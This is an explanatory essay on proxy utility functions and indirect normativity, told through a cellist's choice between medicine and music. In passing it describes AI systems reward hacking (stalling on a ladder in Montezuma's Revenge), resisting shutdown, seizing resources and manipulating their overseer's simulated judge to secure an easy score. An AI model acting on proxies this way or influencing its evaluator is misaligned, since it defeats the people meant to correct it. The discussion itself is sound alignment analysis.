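They show that if there is a bad state in which no feature can rise without another falling, then some proxy that increases with every feature has its maximum at that state. In their example, a restaurant's AI system values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Under some weighting of the two, it would serve as many meals as possible to thoroughly dissatisfied customers.

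Cross and colleagues stress that they prove only that such proxies exist, not that they are likely. In the happiness and beauty example, a proxy that gives happiness twice its proper weight leads to a true utility of about 6.47, which is 0.17 below the maximum. At ten times the proper weight, true utility falls to about 5.05, and the proxy eliminates beauty altogether only at nineteen times. So with this budget, a rough guess at the weight of music would serve the cellist much better than leaving music out.

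Other mistakes are more serious, because a utility function can be right almost everywhere and still have its maximum at the one place where it is wrong. Cross and colleagues describe a railway junction where two trains can each go straight or turn. People value the four results at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, with 0 for the crash that happens if both trains turn. If a proxy matches the first three values but assigns 1 to the crash, anyone who maximises it will cause a crash.

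A milder mistake is to count a means as an end. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, gives an example with three situations. The ordinary one is worth 0 per period, a necessary step towards a goal is worth −1, and the goal itself is worth a large amount, say 20. After reaching the goal, the agent returns to the ordinary situation and usually stays there for a long time.

Suppose the wait lasts fifty periods on average. A full cycle takes 52 periods and yields a true utility of 19, so working towards the goal is worth about 0.37 per period. Let the proxy assign 1 to the necessary step, because it is a sign of progress. Under the proxy, staying on that step forever scores 1 per period, while the full cycle scores about 0.4. The agent therefore stays there and gets a true utility of −1 per period, the worst possible result.

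Van Roy reports that something like this happened with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to climb a ladder to reach a key. People judged short clips of play, and the system trained on their judgements stalled at the top of the ladder. A cellist who valued hours of practice in themselves might likewise never audition.

### Neth's dilemma

According to decision theory, an agent should maximise a utility function, but Neth argues that broad and narrow utility functions are both bad candidates. A broad utility function is sensitive to everything that matters, so it may be right, but nobody can write it down. A narrow one, which covers only a few things such as money, is easy to write down but leads to proxy failure when someone pursues it far enough.

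Chess is one exception. As Van Roy notes, a player who cares only about winning can assign 1 to every winning position, −1 to every losing one and 0 to the rest. Everything else on the board matters only as a means to winning, though few people could describe what matters in their lives so briefly.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, try to calculate how much one would have to write. In the simplest version of their model, each outcome is either safe or unsafe, and a highly capable agent maximises a proxy over the attainable outcomes. Suppose one outcome in a hundred is safe, the designer wants the agent to reach a safe one at least half the time, and each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The proxy must then contain at least 2.3 million bits of information about what the designer values. Most of this is a contingency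 plan, since the designer doesn't know in advance which safe outcomes will be available. For an AI system that manages a company's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that one outcome might take terabytes to describe, and that the plan might need to include millions or billions of outcomes.

The calculation assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. A second theorem assumes that the agent generalises perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between them. People's values seem to generalise much further. Someone who hates being in pain in one situation will hate it in nearly every other, and can say so in a sentence. So the claim that nobody can write down a broad utility function is plausible, but neither theorem proves it for people like the cellist.

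Neth infers that decision procedures that maximise a metric, including those of cost-benefit analysis and effective altruism, are often self-defeating in the long run. How much this matters in practice depends on whether people pursue one fixed metric indefinitely, and most of the remedies Neth considers are ways to avoid doing that.

### Obeying the axioms

An agent whose preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms already has a utility function, so perhaps nobody needs to write one down. Neth replies that satisfying the axioms gives very little guidance. The cellist could value the orchestra seat at 120 or at 200 and satisfy them either way, and an AI system could satisfy them and still kill everyone.

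We could instead ask such a system to obey the axioms and learn our preferences. But if our preferences satisfied the axioms, learning them would be equivalent to learning our utility function, which is no easier than constructing a proxy. The cellist's preferences don't satisfy the axioms, so this remedy assumes she has already solved her problem.

### Changing the proxy

A more promising idea, though easy to do badly, is to maximise a proxy for a while and then replace it. *Why Agent Foundations?* retells a story about a Soviet nail factory. Planners rewarded the factory for the number of nails it made, so it produced tiny nails, more like thumbtacks. When the planners switched to rewarding total weight, the factory produced heavy lumps of steel.

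Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose a systematic way to choose the next proxy. The sensitivity of a feature is the amount of true utility that a little more of the budget would buy if the optimiser spent it on that feature:

sensitivity of feature i = (∂u/∂sᵢ) / (∂c/∂sᵢ).

At (4, 2) in Neth's example, a little more budget yields four times as much beauty as happiness, so the optimiser should stop maximising happiness. If the proxy switches to beauty there, the state moves back along the budget limit and reaches the best state at (3.32, 3.32). At that point the proxy must switch again or the optimiser must stop. Otherwise, the optimiser will keep increasing beauty until no happiness is left.

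With more features, at each stage the proxy should contain only the most and least sensitive ones, while everything else stays fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that true utility then converges to its maximum, given Compactness and some assumptions about the shapes of the functions.

Even holding the omitted features fixed would help a lot. From (3, 3), an optimiser that is not allowed to change beauty can raise happiness only to 3.58, giving a true utility of 6.58, which is almost the best possible. From (2, 2), it can raise happiness to 4, giving a true utility of 6.

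Neth objects that we use a proxy because we lack the knowledge these remedies require. Different features matter in different states, so we would have to be able to measure all of them. To calculate sensitivities, we would have to know the true utility. Keeping a feature fixed is hard if we can't measure it, and the proof of convergence relies on Compactness, which Neth has already rejected. Requiring good results on several proxies at once can help, but they may all miss the same thing. Still, Neth accepts that changing the proxy can sometimes prevent proxy failure.

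### Stopping early

The remedy Neth calls "chill optimization" needs less knowledge, because the agent only has to notice whether things are getting better or worse, not measure true utility. The agent maximises the best proxy it can think of, stops when true utility starts to fall, and looks for a better proxy. It may not reach the best state, or even improve on where it started, since the first step can already do harm. But stopping prevents the long decline shown in the lower half of the table.

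Marklund and colleagues have a result that supports limiting optimisation. They compare the agent with one that knows nothing about its surroundings or what the designer values. However little information about those values the designer can convey, some proxy, optimised to some limited degree, does better than the ignorant agent. This result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, requires that some of the ignorant agent's best policies turn out better than others, and it doesn't show how to find the right degree of optimisation. Cross and colleagues also favour designs that limit optimisation, such as the quantilizer, which picks an action from the top few per cent rather than the very best one.

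The main difficulty with stopping early is noticing the decline. Neth points out that the effects of a proxy may take time to appear, and that the features we can't measure may be the ones getting worse. Things may also get worse for unrelated reasons, such as a natural disaster, while the proxy is doing good. An AI system may also resist being switched off.

Vague preferences are less of an obstacle. Suppose the cellist starts at (3, 3) and devotes more and more of her life to patients. Until the budget runs out, she gives up no music, and her utility rises under every function in her set. After that, she has to give up music for each further unit of x, at a rate that starts at 1.5 units. That trade is good if w is 1/2 and bad if w is 1, so she can't tell whether she is still gaining. At about (3.74, 2.74) the rate reaches 2 units, and beyond that point each further step lowers her utility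 under every function in her set.

If she stops there, she is better off than at the start on all of them, with a score of 5.1 rather than 4.5 when w is 1/2, and 9.2 rather than 9 when w is 2. She has used the proxy to improve her life without deciding what music is worth. But she used her own preferences to decide when to stop, so the proxy has not replaced them.

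## Defining utility as the result of idealised reflection

The cellist could safely count patients because she kept checking the count against her own preferences, but those preferences still don't determine what an orchestra seat is worth. She could also write a formalisation that leaves the number out and defines the seat's worth as whatever value she would give it after a hundred years of thinking, in good health, with every book and experience she asked for.

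This indirect definition equates utility with whatever a specified process of reflection would output, without stating the output. Writers on AI safety call this indirect normativity, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The reference entry *Indirect normativity* gives the example of specifying an AI's values as what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions.

The cellist's declaration isn't yet a formalisation, since "thinking" and "good health" are about as vague as her preferences. In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replaced such words with mathematics. He presented the result as the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without any restrictions, but he did not consider it an adequate way to control an AI.

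### The 2012 definition

The definition combines a mathematical model of a particular person's brain, H, with a hypothetical computer of unlimited power, T:

1. Researchers record data about the person, such as images of her brain.
2. H is the simplest model that fits the data. Given what the person sees and hears, it determines what she does.
3. T is an ideal computer that runs any program H writes. The formal specification of a programming language such as Python, with unlimited memory, is enough to define it.
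4. H works at T's terminal for as long as she needs and finally enters a number. That number is the utility.

Nobody has to run any of this. The definition refers only to the number H would enter.

H enters a single number rather than a utility function that an AI could apply to possible worlds. The number can still depend on what the AI does, because H can use T to simulate the AI. Suppose H writes a program that works out how the AI behaves in a world like ours, and she enters 0.9 if the AI helps people and 0.2 if it doesn't. An AI that knew this and aimed for a high number would help people. The AI and H never interact, but her number depends on what the AI's program does, much as the predictor's payment in counterfactual mugging depends on the agent's strategy.

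*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares the definition to defining n as the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰. This fixes n exactly, although no computer could count that far. Mathematicians can still estimate n, since the prime number theorem implies that roughly one in every 9 × 10²⁹ numbers below the limit is prime. An AI would also have to act on estimates of H's number.

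There is some number of primes below the limit, but H might never enter a number. If she starts a program that runs forever, the terminal hangs and the utility is undefined. T could stop any program after, say, a million years, but Christiano wants H to be able to run programs of any length. No program can work out in general whether another program will ever stop, so there is no complete safeguard. One reader suggested keeping the cutoff and adding to T an oracle, an imaginary component that answers such questions in one step. The definition would still be precise, but an AI would find it somewhat harder to reason about.

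### Predicting a person instead of interpreting her

An indirect definition doesn't require anyone to separate the cellist's goals from her mistakes in advance, which an observer of her behaviour couldn't do. H only has to behave as the cellist would, and if fear has kept her from auditioning, H has centuries to notice and correct for this. In a later exchange with a researcher who wanted to extract values from behaviour, Christiano said that his approach only requires predicting what a person will do as she reflects, not knowing how her mind is structured.

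Another participant pointed out that researchers can test short-term predictions of behaviour against reality, whereas they would see no sign if a procedure for extracting values went wrong. Such tests wouldn't cover a century of reflection, though, because nobody could check what H does in year eighty.

The process can also deal with conflicts among a person's values. Christiano says that if the members of a committee disagree, their reflection includes whatever deliberation they use to reach a compromise. H could settle the conflict between patients and music in a similar way, without an outsider having to choose a weight. But someone still has to assume that what H says at the end is what counts, and observation can't supply that assumption.

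*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* argues that the people who build H would make further ethical decisions under the guise of technical ones. For example, they would have to decide whether H can feel hunger, which makes people less charitable but also helps them sympathise with others. According to the essay, the result would probably depend strongly on each such decision, especially after hundreds of simulated years. Christiano's rule of taking the simplest model that fits the data leaves less to the builders' discretion, since they don't list H's features by hand. They still have to decide which data to collect, and what H eats and feels while she works.

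Minds are also fragile, so a slightly faulty copy of a brain might not think properly. Christiano replies that this fragility makes a person easier to specify, because a slightly wrong model makes bad predictions and researchers can reject it. But researchers can only catch errors that show up in the data, so they would miss one that appears only after the model has spent decades alone at a terminal.

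Data can contain far more about a person's values than she could write down. A set of brain scans easily contains more than the 2.3 million bits that one proxy in the previous section needed, although most of the data would have nothing to do with values.

One of Christiano's readers objected that a village fool would fail at the task, and asked how we know that a reasonably intelligent person would succeed. Christiano replied that people can reason about what the process would output, so an equally clever AI could too. This addresses how intelligent the AI must be, but not how intelligent H must be, which remains a question even when it is clear whose brain to use, as it is for the cellist.

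### Centuries at a terminal

One reader compared the simulation to being kidnapped, put in a box and told to spend the rest of your life answering one moral question. The reader expected that you would become resentful, might be mentally ill after ten years and might give the wrong answer out of spite. Entertainment could distract you or change your values. If the simulation ended as soon as you answered, you might think mostly about your impending death.

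Christiano replied that H would have unlimited computing power and would probably begin by building herself an extremely pleasant place to work. She could also create colleagues by copying herself, modelling other people, or simulating worlds like Earth and reconstructing people from them.

Readers found problems with this too. H might program an attractive companion and put off the question indefinitely. Her early decisions about her surroundings would affect her later ones, so small differences at the start could lead to different answers. To build a community, she would have to organise it alone and keep everyone's values, including her own, from drifting, which one reader considered far too hard for one person. She might also refuse to simulate worlds like Earth, since some of them would contain terrible suffering.

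Christiano himself noted that H would soon realise that her situation was hypothetical. He said that in her place he would change his views about how much people in hypothetical situations matter. Such a change could affect everything else she concludes.

Longer reflection also gives H more time to make mistakes. Suppose that each year she has one chance in a thousand of making a mistake that she will never correct. She has about a 90% chance of avoiding such mistakes for a hundred years, but only about a 37% chance for a thousand. Whoever writes the definition has to weigh this risk against the benefits of longer reflection, and *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* doubts that anyone has good intuitions about how long the simulation should run. The essay allows that H's views might eventually stabilise, but philosophers disagree about whether reflection converges.

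One reader suggested testing such a process under ideal conditions to see whether it passes basic sanity checks. The cellist could test a short version by spending a month in the country with her books, but even if the month went well, she would learn little about how a century would go.

### Reasoning about an answer nobody can compute

An agent can maximise the expected value of a quantity without knowing the quantity. Suppose the cellist thinks there is a 60% chance that reflection would lead her to value the orchestra seat at 130 and a 40% chance that it would lead her to value it at 200. The seat's expected value is then 158, so the cello has an expected utility of 0.3 × 158 + 0.7 × 50 = 82.4, compared with 80 for medicine.

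The indirect definition gives her something to estimate. Her preferences left the value of the seat open, but what she would say at the end of a specified process is a hypothetical question of fact, and she can assign probabilities to the possible answers. Her choice now depends on those probabilities. If she thinks 130 has an 80% chance, the expected value falls to 144 and she chooses medicine. She may have no better grounds for 60% than she had for a value of 170.

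An AI that starts with only the formula has less information, but Christiano argues that it could still form well-founded beliefs about what scores well. If it can carry out any reasoning that people can, it will realise that torturing people would probably score badly and will avoid it.

A reader replied with a modified definition that uses a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that is easy to compute from a file but practically impossible to reverse. The new definition replaces the brain data with its hash and specifies a search through all possible files for the one that matches. It then continues as before, so H, T and the final number are the same. People who know where the hash came from can still infer that torture would score badly. An AI with only the formula can't recover the data to work this out, so the definition is useless to it despite being exactly right.

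Christiano's original post allowed for an AI that couldn't do such reasoning itself. He wrote that it could borrow people's models of one another, or ask people directly, as long as it recognised how well they predict one another. The reader doubted that either would work. To borrow people's models, the AI would first need a usable model of a person, and it might not have enough computing power to build one even from the original brain data. It also couldn't ask about torture unless somebody had formalised what "torture" means. Today's AI systems learn a great deal about people from human writing, which weakens this part of the objection, but such a system would still have to work out that the H in its formula is a person.

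Other readers worried about what the AI would do before it understood its goal. The AI only has to reason about H's work, not run it, but it might try to seize every available resource to compute the answer. One reader thought that an AI that could see it should take over the world could also see that it should do so without destroying anything. This reader was more concerned that, with a realistic amount of computing power, the AI would never do anything.

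### Influence on the process

An AI that wants H to enter a high number has a reason to influence her. One reader pointed out that if H's decisions depend on what the AI would do, the AI might use this to make her choose a definition that is easy to maximise. For example, it might behave well in H's simulations only if she enters a number near 1 regardless of what else the AI does.

Another participant replied that H should keep the AI out. If her work takes no outside input and she never runs the AI inside T, the AI can affect how well things score but not the people who decide what counts as a good score. But H's number was supposed to depend on the AI because she could simulate it. The reader who raised the problem thought Christiano would treat keeping the AI out as a safety rule that H and her colleagues could relax once they knew how to study the AI safely.

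In the same discussion, the arrangement was described as a trade. H cares about our world but has to rely on the AI to act in it, and the AI cares only about the number H enters. The hope is that the AI will make our world very good and H will enter a high number in return. If this view is right, H needs to be good at negotiation as well as philosophy.

Outsiders might also put pressure on the AI. In the discussion of *an argument against indirect normativity*, one participant accepts that a remote attacker could use blackmail to take control of an AI whose designers had not prepared for it. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) describe such blackmail in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. A researcher who can perfectly predict an agent has a computer virus that will cost them both at least $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million within a day. The researcher deploys the virus only if the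 agent will pay, so an agent that would refuse never faces the threat. An agent that considers only the effects of its present choice will pay once the virus is in place, because paying is cheaper, and so the researcher deploys the virus against it.

The participant replies that blackmail also threatens AI systems with directly stated goals, so it isn't a special objection to indirect definitions. This seems right for the AI. But H may also be a target if she simulates worlds that contain blackmailers and cares about what happens in them.

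### Selfish values and the single number

The cellist wants an orchestra seat for herself. H shares this desire, but once H knows her situation, she may want a seat for H, in an orchestra inside T. One of Christiano's readers raised this as a general problem with selfish values. If the simulated people decide that selfishness is right, or that their values have a large selfish component, they will make the AI serve them instead of the biological people outside. The reader thought that other indirect definitions would also struggle to capture selfish values. Another reader feared that even an AI that weighted everyone equally would neglect the rest of us, because the simulated people would outnumber us.

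One remedy would be to ask H only what the original cellist should do on Monday morning. The answer would then be about the right person, whatever H wanted for herself. But this remedy assumes that H still cares enough about the original to answer honestly after a century apart.

Another participant in the discussion doubted that a single number could express anyone's values, since it isn't clear what kinds of worlds would have to be compared or why a real number would be enough. Christiano answers that H can use the number to control the AI's behaviour in detail. For example, she might enter a high number only if the AI replaced itself with a different sort of agent that acts on her values, so the number itself wouldn't have to describe them.

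That is a good reply for someone who wants to control an AI, but it helps the cellist less, because she wants to know how her careers compare. After two centuries, H might conclude that they are on a par. She could say so in words, but if she had to give each career a number, she would have to rank one above the other or declare a tie. A tie would imply that even a tiny pay rise in one career would make it the better one, and H may deny this as firmly as the cellist does.

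### Christiano's second definition

In 2021 Christiano published a new definition and explained what he thought was wrong with the old one. His main concern, which was also behind the hash example, was that an AI capable of acquiring power might be unable to reason about such an abstract definition. A smaller concern was that the hypothetical people would be very unlike real ones and might therefore reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones from ours.

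The new definition is part of his work on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows. It defines utility using answers to questions that a powerful AI should find easy, such as how ordinary people will respond to something and what will happen in the future. People do the reflecting in the real world, where an AI protects them. Each person can delegate the decision to someone a little further along, perhaps her own future self, so a chain of small steps replaces the centuries at a terminal. The people along the chain describe what they want their future to be like. If the AI could have achieved this better in another possible future, it considers that future instead.

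The cellist might delegate to the person she would be after a month of visiting wards and sitting in on rehearsals. That person might delegate to the person she would be a year later. The AI would never have to predict someone very different from the people around it.

A critic of the 2012 version also questioned this one. A long chain may lead to someone in a very improbable future, and an AI that predicts likely futures well may predict hers badly. The person at the end of the chain will also be occupied with her own life. One could copy her into a simulation, explain the cellist's situation and ask what the cellist should do tonight, but the copy would know that she was not in the real world, a situation the new definition was designed to avoid. Christiano replied that he wants to delegate only to people very similar to those who will actually exist, and to ask them only about their own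 futures.

He also admits a difficulty similar to the problem of selfish values. Suppose someone in a possible future realises that things went wrong earlier. If she says so, the AI may choose another path, on which she never exists, so she has a reason to say that all is well. If people in every possible future approve of their own future, the AI has no incentive to acquire the resources they will need. For such reasons, Christiano doubts that the strong form of the proposal can work. But he thinks that many other approaches face worse versions of the problem, and that the ones that seem to avoid it do so by being vague about what "values" means.

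### Ku's and Leake's proposals

Christiano lets H decide how to reflect, whereas Ku's proposal, the subject of *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart*, specifies what counts as better reflection. It assumes unlimited computation and a complete causal model of the world. A program identifies the decision procedure that a brain implements, then works out which utility function the brain would arrive at if it made better decisions about what to value and how to decide, without "unrelated distortions of value". This doesn't require a person to stay sane through a hundred years at a terminal, but the programmer has to define distortion in advance, and one reader asked how anyone could measure it.

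A questioner in the discussion of the talk prefers Christiano's 2012 version because it is more agnostic about metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what could make them true. They also suspect that people's fundamental norms leave their moral views largely undetermined, and that status games determine much of what the norms leave open. If so, Ku's program might have no unique answer to find.

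Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval is part of an attempt to give AI a goal defined entirely in mathematics. It doesn't need a separate model of a brain. A person finds a question in a computer file, thinks for some time, and saves an answer in another file. The definition locates both files in a mathematical description of the universe and uses that description to determine what the answer would have been if the question had been different. The person can use the answer to request another round with a new question, so many short intervals can add up to a long reflection. Each round starts with a fresh person, which limits how far anyone's values can drift, but that person learns about earlier rounds only through the question. The description of the universe must also be accurate enough to locate the files and work out what would have happened between them.

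### Leaving decision theory to the process

Even with a utility from H for every possible world, the AI would need to know how likely each world would be if it took a given action. Decision theorists disagree about how to interpret this "if". Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the dispute with an agent that invests in the stock market and faces a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher knows whether there is a scandal and can perfectly predict the agent. The researcher sends a message asking for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent will refuse.

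Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by what the agent should expect to be true, given that it takes that action. Once the message has arrived, paying is a sign that there is no scandal, with a loss of $100 million, and refusing is a sign that there is one, with a loss of $150 million. So the agent pays, although this has no effect on whether there is a scandal. The expected losses show how expensive this is:

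| The agent's policy | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | Gets the message, loses $100 million | No message, loses $150 million | $100.2 million |
| Refuse when asked | No message, loses nothing | Gets the message, loses $150 million | $0.6 million |

Causal decision theory counts only what an action brings about, so it correctly recommends refusing here. But it also recommends paying the researcher with the virus.

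Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, an essay from Christiano's blog on AI control, proposes leaving this question to the process of reflection too. Instead of asking for the utility U of each possible world, it defines the value of each possible action:

U′(a) = how good I would consider action a, once I had finished reflecting.

The process then has to work out the right decision theory and the right beliefs. The essay suggests that U′ may be easier to define than U. Possible worlds are so large and complex that we might have to become very different people to evaluate them, whereas actions are more familiar. Using U′ also avoids specifying which worlds a utility function must rank. Judging an action requires understanding its consequences, but the process only has to be as wise as the AI. If we would like an action for some reason the AI can't anticipate, that reason can't affect what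 the AI does.

Soares and Fallenstein object that before delegating decision theory, we would have to trust the AI to make that decision. While the AI is still working out what the process would conclude, it needs some way of choosing what to investigate and how to respond to a blackmailer.

Christiano acknowledges a related problem. A powerful AI probably won't just evaluate every action and take the best one, because it also has to decide how to think. Maximising U could be a useful principle for organising such a system, but it isn't clear that maximising U′ would be a satisfactory substitute. Christiano considers this the best reason to study decision theory now, though he still thinks we might be able to leave the subject to an AI.

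### What the cellist would be accepting

A definition over actions suits the cellist, since she could ask how she would judge enrolling in medical school after long reflection. The answer is definite if the process is fully specified and eventually stops. A full specification has to include the order of H's experiences, because H may end up with different values if she spends her first decade on hospital wards and her second in orchestras than if she does the reverse. The cellist therefore has to choose an order, and she may have no more reason to prefer one order to the other than to prefer 170 to 140.

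She also has to endorse the answer without seeing it. When someone offered her 170, she could work out what it implied for other choices and reject it if the implications seemed wrong. With an indirect definition, she can examine only the process. One advantage is that the final judgement would come from someone who began as her and had more time and information. But H could still settle on something slightly different from the right utility function. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* raises the possibility that the right function stands out so clearly that almost anyone would eventually find it, but treats this as too uncertain to stake the future on. If H misses it, the indirect definition has produced another proxy, which is far more dangerous when a powerful AI acts on it than when a cellist uses it to choose between two careers.

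Her main difficulty is that, in practice, she can consult only her present guess about what H would say. The definition gives her a reason to improve that guess and a way to calculate how much improving it is worth. In the earlier case, she gives 130 a 60% chance and 200 a 40% chance. If she chooses now, she picks the cello and expects 82.4. If she could first find out which value she would settle on, she would choose medicine (80) at 130 and the cello (95) at 200, for an average of 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 95 = 86. Finding out would therefore be worth up to 3.6 points on a scale where the hospital post is worth 100.

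A month on a ward and a month with an orchestra would probably give her only part of that information. They might also change her values, which would be a problem if she were trying to discover what she already preferred. Under the indirect definition, this doesn't matter as long as the process would have produced the same change anyway.

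## Whether an agent should accept such a formalisation over its own preferences

Suppose the cellist's best guess is that she would settle on a value of 170 after long reflection. The cello then scores 0.3 × 170 + 0.7 × 50 = 86, against 80 for medicine. A utility function with this value is definite and usable, so the only remaining test is whether she endorses it. But she can judge the function only by the vague preferences it is meant to replace.

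### The circularity of endorsement

Where she already has a firm preference and the function agrees with it, she has some reason to trust the function but doesn't need it. Where her preferences leave a comparison open, they give her no reason to fill it in one way rather than another. Suppose a second function differs only in assigning the orchestra seat 140 instead of 170. The cello then scores 77, less than medicine. All her firm preferences fit both functions, so any argument from those preferences for 170 is an equally good argument for 140. Where a function contradicts one of her preferences, she has a reason to reject it.

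That reason need not be decisive. If the function matches forty of her firm judgements and conflicts with one she holds weakly, she may decide to give up the weak one. Philosophers call this mutual adjustment of principles and particular judgements reflective equilibrium. But she would be revising one of her preferences in light of the others, and the function would only have revealed the conflict.

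She may also have a general preference that favours some functions over others, such as a wish not to choose her career out of fear. In that case the comparison was less open than it seemed, and she can discard the functions that don't fit the wish. If several remain, she faces the same problem with fewer functions.

Strohmaier and Messerli point out in *Preference Change* that filling a gap in one's preferences is a change of preference. They also describe someone who prefers Shakespeare to Goethe and Melville to Shakespeare, and who might come to prefer Melville to Goethe on realising that anything else would violate transitivity. The cellist would also be changing her preferences by adopting 170, but unlike that person's, her existing preferences don't determine which way to change.

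The same problem affects the demand that she have a utility function at all. A comment on the forum post *Against utility functions* argues that the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms can be a norm only for someone with a meta-preference for having preferences that lead to certain results. An agent could even have a preference against maximising expected utility. *A desire that thwarts decision theory* imagines someone who likes apples but has a stronger basic desire not to maximise it. Suppose an apple is worth 1 to this person, a banana is worth 0, and choosing an option that maximises expected utility is worth −2.

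| Suppose the maximum is | Apple scores | Banana scores | Then the maximum is really |
|---|---|---|---|
| The apple alone | −1 | 0 | The banana |
| The banana alone | 1 | −2 | The apple |
| Both | −1 | −2 | The apple alone |

Every assumption leads to a contradiction, so at least one option has no well-defined expected utility. Few people have a basic desire of this kind. Someone who merely dislikes doing calculations before a big decision doesn't raise this problem, because a utility function can assign negative utility to doing them.

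### The function as a tool, a statement or a goal

If the cellist adopts the function as a tool, the circularity does little harm. She has to choose a career somehow, and she may well prefer a method to none, much as an agent might commit in advance to a completion. Her preferences don't favour 170 over 140, but a method for breaking deadlocks can be arbitrary, like a coin toss. She would then follow the function only where she has no preference of her own.

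If the cellist takes the function as a statement of her values, it has to be correct. Its agreement with her other judgements is evidence that it is correct about the two careers only if she has a preference between them, perhaps without knowing it. We trust a thermometer at temperatures we can't check because it was right at those we could, but this works only because there is a temperature to measure. If the careers are on a par or the comparison is vague, there is nothing for 170 to be correct about, and the function with 140 matches her forty other judgements equally well.

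If she came to value the maximum for its own sake, she would endorse whichever of the two functions she had adopted. Any reason to choose one over the other would therefore have to come from her judgement before the change, when she has only her vague preferences to go on.

To avoid this circularity, the agent needs a standard that differs from her present preferences but that she still has some reason to follow. The usual candidate is what she would want if she were better informed and had thought more carefully.

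### Deferring to a better-informed self

Few people would say that all of a person's preferences are beyond criticism. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) objects to the relativist view that disapproving of something is enough to make it wrong for you. If that were true, moral progress would be impossible and reflection would be pointless.

In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton gave the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk, which is hard to digest, would make him feel worse. A fully informed version of Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids. On Railton's account, what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of that person would want the actual person to want. The informed version doesn't have to want the same thing for themselves. A cellist who knew everything about auditions would have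 no use for a class on preparing for them, but she could still want the actual cellist to take it.

In *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, Lewis (2009) defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. The definition leaves open what valuing is, which conditions are ideal and who "we" are, questions Lewis raises immediately. Smith (1989) offers a related theory of what makes actions right, and sees it as partly derived from a theory of value, not as a rival to Lewis's. Some theories of this kind add that all fully rational people would eventually agree.

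If any of these views is correct, a formalisation could have authority that doesn't come from the cellist's present preferences. She ought to accept 170 if her adviser would want her to act on it. The simulated person at a terminal in Christiano's definition is such an adviser. People already defer to such advisers in small ways. For example, the cellist refuses to decide her future at midnight after a bad concert because she expects to see things better in the morning.

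The view is most convincing when the adviser corrects a mistake about means. Lonnie, for example, wants to feel better but is wrong about what would help. The cellist's difficulty is different, because facts about hospitals and orchestras don't determine how to weigh patients against music. An adviser who knew all these facts might still be unable to rank the careers without something more than information, perhaps knowing what it is like to live each life.

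### Whether one adviser can weigh different lives

David Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) questioned whether one adviser could know this. If the adviser lives the two lives one after the other, the first affects her experience of the second. After thirty years of treating dying patients, she can't find out what a rehearsal is like for someone who has only ever been a musician. Sobel considered an adviser who forgets each life before starting the next and regains all the memories at the end. But how she reacts to them will depend on her character at that point, and it isn't clear what her character should be. Rosati worried that an adviser who could take up every point of view would be so unlike the original person that the original person might have no reason to care what she thought.

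One reply is that the adviser needn't be perfect. If the cellist had spent a year on a ward and a year as a substitute player, she would be better placed to decide than she is now, and we don't usually ask more of an adviser than that. This is a fair defence of taking advice, but it gives up the idea of a single judge whose verdict settles everything, since two partly informed advisers may disagree.

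### Why idealise at all?

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asks why theories that base value on our attitudes should correct those attitudes first. You check your watch's battery because a weak one might make the watch show the wrong time. But if the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right, and you would have no such reason to check. On the theories Enoch is criticising, nothing is valuable independently of our attitudes. So if the cellist's attitudes make an orchestra seat valuable to her, it is unclear why the attitudes she would have after correction should count for more.

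One answer is that an attitude can confer value only on what it is about. If the cellist imagines orchestral life as an endless series of solos, she is longing for something other than the seat she might be offered. Another answer is that attitudes formed under some conditions may count for more, as with colour. Perhaps a tomato is red only because of how it looks to us, yet we give more weight to how it looks in daylight than under a blue lamp.

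Sobel was among those who answered Enoch, despite his doubts about fully informed advisers. *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* continues the exchange and repeats the complaint that philosophers with such theories usually privilege some of our actual responses rather than counting them all. Dale Dorsey thinks both critics and defenders have missed how different the roles of idealisation can be.

The answer about solos seems right for false beliefs. It doesn't justify making the adviser braver or calmer than the cellist, because a frightened person's wish for an orchestra seat is still a wish for that seat. Perhaps the cellist would like to be braver and calmer when she decides. That is a good reason for her to listen to a braver and calmer adviser, but it is one of her present preferences, so the adviser's authority would rest on the preferences the adviser was supposed to correct.

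### Reflection that ends in different places

Even if the cellist would defer to whatever she would conclude on reflection, there may be no single conclusion. Joe Carlsmith considers an argument that AI systems could end up with almost any goals after reflection, because their minds will be tangled and the result will depend on exactly how they resolve their conflicts. He asks which part of this argument doesn't apply to humans. A failed prediction can expose a false belief, but nothing similar corrects ultimate aims, so many different sets of aims could each be coherent and stable. People might still converge, but Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient empirical hypothesis that so far lacks a defence.

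Unless that hypothesis is true, the cellist needs a reason to prefer some paths of reflection to others. She could ask for a path free of distortion, but it is hard to say what counts as distortion. Suppose a summer with a charismatic teacher would convince her that nothing compares with music. If the teacher could just as easily have convinced her to live for surgery, she has grounds to suspect indoctrination rather than insight. Yet her love of the cello also began by chance, because there happened to be one in the house, and she doesn't regard that love as a distortion. If there is no independent truth about what the seat is worth, somebody has to decide which influences are legitimate.

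She could choose a path using her present views about how to reflect, but those views are probably as vague as her views about careers. Treating them as final would also make her infallible about method, and people turned to idealisation to avoid that kind of infallibility.

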